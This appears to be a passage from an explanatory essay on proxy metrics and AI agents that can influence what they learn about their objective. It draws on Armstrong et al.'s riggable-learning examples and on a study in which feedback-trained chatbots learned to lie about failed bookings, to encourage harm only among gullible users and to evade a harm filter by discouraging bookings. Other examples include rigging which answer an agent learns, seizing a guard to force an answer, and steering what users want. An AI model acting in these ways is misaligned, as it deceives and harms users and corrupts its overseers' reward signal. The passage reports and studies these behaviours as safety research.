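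Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, built a larger artificial case of this kind. Across users, the proxy had a correlation of 0.77 with the true outcome, but choosing the option with the highest proxy produced an outcome 50% lower than choosing at random. They recommend checking whether the options with the highest average proxy also have the highest average outcome. On a real system that sent five kinds of push notification, the correlation between these averages was −0.80. This is worrying, although five options are too few to be sure.

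A hidden cause that affects both early and later listening can also make the old data misleading. People with a lot of free time listen more in both the first week and the second month. A reminder can increase first-week listening without giving anyone more free time, so the old data will overstate its later benefit. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that this can happen even when a change affects the later outcome only through the early behaviour.

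*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that an effect seldom changes from good to bad over time. In 200 experiments at Netflix, for instance, the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months 95% of the time. The exceptions include changes to the quality of content. When Facebook removed some measures of quality from its ranking for a group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years.

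This is reassuring about ordinary product changes, but less so about a system that searches for whatever raises an early number. One of the experts explained that even if engagement at 7 days has predicted engagement at 60 days, a team can raise the 7-day figure by sending a notification every seven days, and it then no longer predicts the 60-day figure. Long experiments are also a biased sample, since companies usually stop obviously bad changes early.

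Some early signals seem more reliable than others. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) looked for behaviour that preceded a lasting increase in use of a recommendation service. For several shallow signals, the correlation with that increase changed sign once the researchers accounted for how much content people had been shown. For saving items and engaging deeply with varied content, it stayed positive. These are only correlations, and a system that rewarded saving might get more saves without more lasting interest.

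Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, even for a platform that can conduct only a few. The Spotify filter eventually receives every listener's full record, so it can learn that an old pattern has stopped holding. But if shows start to lose their listeners only in the second month, the system will recommend them for weeks before the loss appears in the data.

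## Agents that can influence what they learn about their objective

Spotify chose the result it wanted, and its filter only had to predict that result. An agent that learns its objective while pursuing it has a further problem, because its actions affect the evidence about what that objective is. If one objective is easier to satisfy than another, the agent may get more reward by acting in ways that produce evidence for the easier one.

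*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. The child earns a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker", but only 1 if it is "doctor", a harder career.

### One question to one parent

The child chooses which parent to ask. How much that choice matters depends on what the child knows about the parents:

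| The parents' answers | Expected reward, asking mother | Expected reward, asking father | Unriggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agree, "banker" or "doctor" equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Independent, each answer equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Yes | No |
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | 10 | 1 | No | No |

A child who knows that the parents disagree can pick a career by picking a parent.

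The last two columns refer to properties that Armstrong and colleagues define. They describe a learning process by P(R | h), the probability of each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. The process is unriggable if the average reward function that the agent expects to learn,

Σ P(h | π) × P(R | h) × R

is the same for every policy π, from any point in the episode onward. The sum covers all histories and reward functions. With independent parents, it equals half the banker's reward plus half the doctor's, whichever parent the child asks.

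A process is uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on facts outside the agent's control:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Here μ is a possible world, such as one in which both parents would say "banker". The history matters only as evidence about which world the agent is in. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

Independent parents fail this stricter condition. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain that banking is the right career, while a child who asks the father becomes certain that medicine is. No single fact about that world can make both conclusions correct.

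In *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, Armstrong compares unriggable learning to looking at a tossed coin. Looking makes the agent certain which side is up, but the agent can't expect in advance to see heads more than half the time. An agent that places the coin heads up is also certain which side is up, but it has learned nothing.

### Playing chess to lose

Even when a learning process is unriggable, an agent may be able to gain reward by changing its objective to an easier one. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its objective is to win with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can swap the objective so that it earns the reward when its opponent wins. With or without the swap, the chance that it ends up wanting white to win is 50%, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning.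 If the agent wins half its games when it tries to win and loses 95% when it tries to lose, the swap raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 0.95.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same optimal behaviour, provided the set of possible worlds is large enough. For the independent parents, they construct it by giving each world its own mixture of the two rewards:

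- both say "banker": 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor
- both say "doctor": 1.5 × doctor − 0.5 × banker
- they disagree: 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor

If the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree. The average of the two mixtures then equals the banker's reward, as in the original process.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent will pursue what people want. The first mixture, for example, penalises success in medicine, which nobody intended. The theorem applies to the chess agent too, so some uninfluenceable process would also lead it to lose on purpose.

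A reader of Armstrong's post raised another objection. Suppose the agent's reward is the amount a person smiles, and the agent cannot change that objective. The learning process is uninfluenceable, but the agent has a strong incentive to drug the person into smiling. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) likewise treats tampering with the reward function and tampering with its inputs as separate problems, each with its own design principles.

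### A loss under every objective

Riggable processes can lead to stranger behaviour. Suppose the parents are sure to disagree, and asking the mother costs 1 whichever career is right.

| Choice | Score under the banker's reward | Score under the doctor's reward | Reward the agent adopts | Score it receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker's | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor's | 1 |

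Asking the father is better under both rewards. The agent still asks the mother, because it will then adopt the reward under which it scores 9, whereas asking the father would lead it to adopt the one under which it scores 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a sure loss of this kind. They also prove that any riggable process will lead an agent to accept such a loss if its candidate rewards are replaced with suitable others and the rest of the process is unchanged.

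### The reward that would have been in the envelope

The proposed remedy is to define the objective by what would have happened without the agent's interference. Suppose the agent has to maximize whatever reward someone writes on paper in an envelope. The agent can't influence what the person wrote an hour ago, but if they will write it in an hour, the agent can write its own. The instruction can instead refer to the reward the person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but this message gives it no information about its objective.

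More generally, the designers choose a default policy π and define the reward in each world μ by what the agent would have learned under that policy:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h)

Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid where an agent can collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. The agent can ask the father, who is one square away, or the mother, who is two squares away. Each turn reduces the reward by 0.1, and an agent that asks nobody weights each career's reward by one half. The default policy is to go to the mother, so the counterfactual agent's objective is whatever she would say. The researchers also treated her answer as correct when they scored both agents.

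| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Reward it expects | Its correct reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

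When the parents disagree, the ordinary agent already knows what the mother will say, but the banker's reward counts in full only after she says it. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoids asking because the answer would reduce the weight on the banker's reward from half to zero.

The counterfactual agent was bound to do well because it was judged by a standard that matched its own objective. The ordinary agent's behaviour is more informative, especially that it doesn't ask a question when it knows the answer would lead to a lower reward.

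Counterfactual learning also requires the agent to model the world well enough to work out what would have happened, and the designers to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. This is a problem for robots and assistants that rely on corrections during a task.

### Why waiting is not enough

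In the paper's definitions, the agent settles on a reward only after the complete history, which is the latest possible point. The child who knows that the parents disagree still chooses the mother. In the envelope example, the earlier message is the safe one because the agent had no chance to affect it.

Separating learning from acting helps only if the agent couldn't have influenced the evidence it learns from. The robot that inferred Alice's preferences from the state of her room arrived after she had finished, so the room was evidence about her alone. If the robot had been moving things around with her all day, the room would also have reflected the robot's actions, even if the robot had waited until evening to draw conclusions.

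A rule that makes an AI wait for more certainty before it commits to an objective can give it an opportunity to manipulate what it learns. In Armstrong's post, an AI asks two guards, one of whom lies, whether people prefer cake or death. It will accept the truthful guard's answer once it is 99% sure which guard that is. When it is 98% sure, it expects the answer to be "cake" but finds death easier to provide. It can stop investigating and never reach 99%, or take control of the guard and force the answer "death" before it commits.

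### Chatbots that target gullible users

Developers who train a chatbot on user ratings usually collect the ratings before training. The chatbot wrote the replies that users rated, so it influenced its own training data. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effects of this with simulated users. In each round, Llama-3-8B-Instruct held conversations, received ratings and was then trained on them.

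In one set of conversations, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but its booking tool failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage violence, theft and drug use when users wanted that encouragement. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had almost always acted properly in these conversations.

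The researchers then reduced the share of therapy users who rewarded harmful encouragement to 2%, and gave those users descriptions that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harm only with those users and to advise everyone else appropriately. An average rating would hardly reveal this, since even a rise in approval from 30% to 90% among the 2% would raise overall approval by only 1.2 percentage points.

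Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change either. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the model's scores on those tests but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to discourage users from booking, which is harder to detect.

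Unlike the child, these models didn't need to plan how to change their objective, because training reinforced replies that earned good ratings. The experiments involved no real users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. The targeting result is the most worrying because it can occur even when only a small minority of users give such feedback.

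Deployed chatbots provide similar but less dramatic evidence. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a chatbot in commercial use, concludes that models of user signals are unsuitable as direct training rewards. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to an early clarifying question, so a model that predicted thumbs-up favoured long replies over questions. Users also tended to give thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and goodbyes are common, which reproduced the problem OpenAI had with GPT-4o. The developers now use these signals only as an additional score when they rank candidate replies.

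*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes an earlier system whose reward model predicted positive reactions from real users. The system produced a measurable gain in live use but also created pressure toward reward hacking. The paper's method predicts several kinds of user behaviour over different periods, so that developers can see which one a hack exploits and penalise it.

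Replacing user ratings with a more careful judge may not be enough. In the study of Claude conversations, Sharma also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it sometimes preferred the reply with more potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions.

### Wants that change through the interaction

So far, the agent has changed only the evidence or its own objective. It may also change what the person wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a recommender system shows them to him anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Each showing is worth −100 by his original wants and 100 by his new ones. If doing nothing is worth 0, the value of three showings depends on which wants the system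 uses:

| Wants used to judge all three showings | Total value |
|---|---|
| Bob's wants at the start | −300 |
| Bob's wants at the time of each showing | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob's wants at the end | 300 |

The system has the strongest incentive to change Bob when it is judged by what he wants at the end, and even a single showing is then worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues compare this to ordinary training on human feedback, in which people judge a reply after it may have persuaded them.

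Learning Bob's wants first and then holding them fixed protects him if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, drawing him back if he begins to lose interest. This approach also doesn't always prevent unwanted influence. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial wants will push him into poetry and keep him there, unhappy. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that values also shift between generations and when circumstances change, so an assistant that treats inferred wants as fixed can end up serving outdated ones even if it hasn't influenced anyone.

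Planning less far ahead removes some incentives and creates others. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist benefits the system only from the third showing on, so a system that doesn't plan that far ahead would not do it. But clickbait benefits the system immediately, and only a system that plans further ahead takes into account the trust that clickbait destroys.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious allows only behaviour that every version of the person would consider at least as good as having no AI, which in Bob's case means the AI does nothing. We can't tell from the numbers alone whether influence is acceptable, because the same numbers could describe a child who hates piano lessons at first and later loves them.

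*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting influence instead of banning it. It compares a person's expected preferences under the AI's policy with those under a baseline policy, and caps both the total difference over time and the size of any single shift. These limits would allow the piano lessons, but also slow, harmful changes that stay within both caps. Someone also has to choose the baseline, much as the designers of a counterfactual agent must choose its default policy.

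### If the true objective is fixed and hidden

Supporters of assistance games reply that the assistant's reward depends on what the person actually wants, so feedback is only evidence of that. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to deceive. If an assistant tricks someone into approving a bad house, its reward is still low because the house isn't what the person wants.

The same reasoning changes the child's problem. Suppose the right career is a fixed fact, equally likely to be banker or doctor, and the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" whichever is right. Their answers are therefore no evidence about the right career, and the probabilities stay at 50% whichever parent the child asks, so the child gains nothing by choosing the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable.

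The argument assumes that what the person wants doesn't depend on the interaction, but in Bob's case it does. The assistant also needs an accurate model of the person. If it treats every thumbs-up as evidence that it did what the person wanted, it will misinterpret the approval it gets by flattering them.

Standard assistance games also assume that people know what they want. In their slot-machine study, Chan and colleagues prove that ignoring a person's learning can leave both parties stuck. Suppose someone tries a new café on a bad day and goes back to their usual one. If a robot always books the café they have chosen most often, it will never give them a reason to change their mind. A robot that models their learning helps by influencing what they learn about their own tastes. It first exposes them to more options, then watches what they choose. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning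 Agent* (2026) studies a related problem, in which an observer sees only such a person's actions and has to estimate the underlying reward at every step.

Even when a person knows what they want and it doesn't change, a perfectly aligned assistant may restrict what they see. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) proves that the assistant can have reason to do this to communicate something it knows, to learn the person's preferences from how they choose without the information, or to make a decision easier for someone who makes mistakes. The second reason disappears if the person can tell the assistant what they prefer.

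Hiding information can prevent mistakes. Suppose insurance plan A is better than plan B by either 1 point or 9, with equal probability, and a person chooses between them according to the model of Jeon and colleagues, with β = 1. A person who knows the exact difference picks the worse plan 27% of the time when it is 1 point and almost never when it is 9, or about 13% of the time overall. A person who knows only that the average difference is 5 picks it 0.7% of the time. Hiding the exact difference helps the person here, but an assistant with a slightly wrong objective could use the same method to steer them toward the worse plan.
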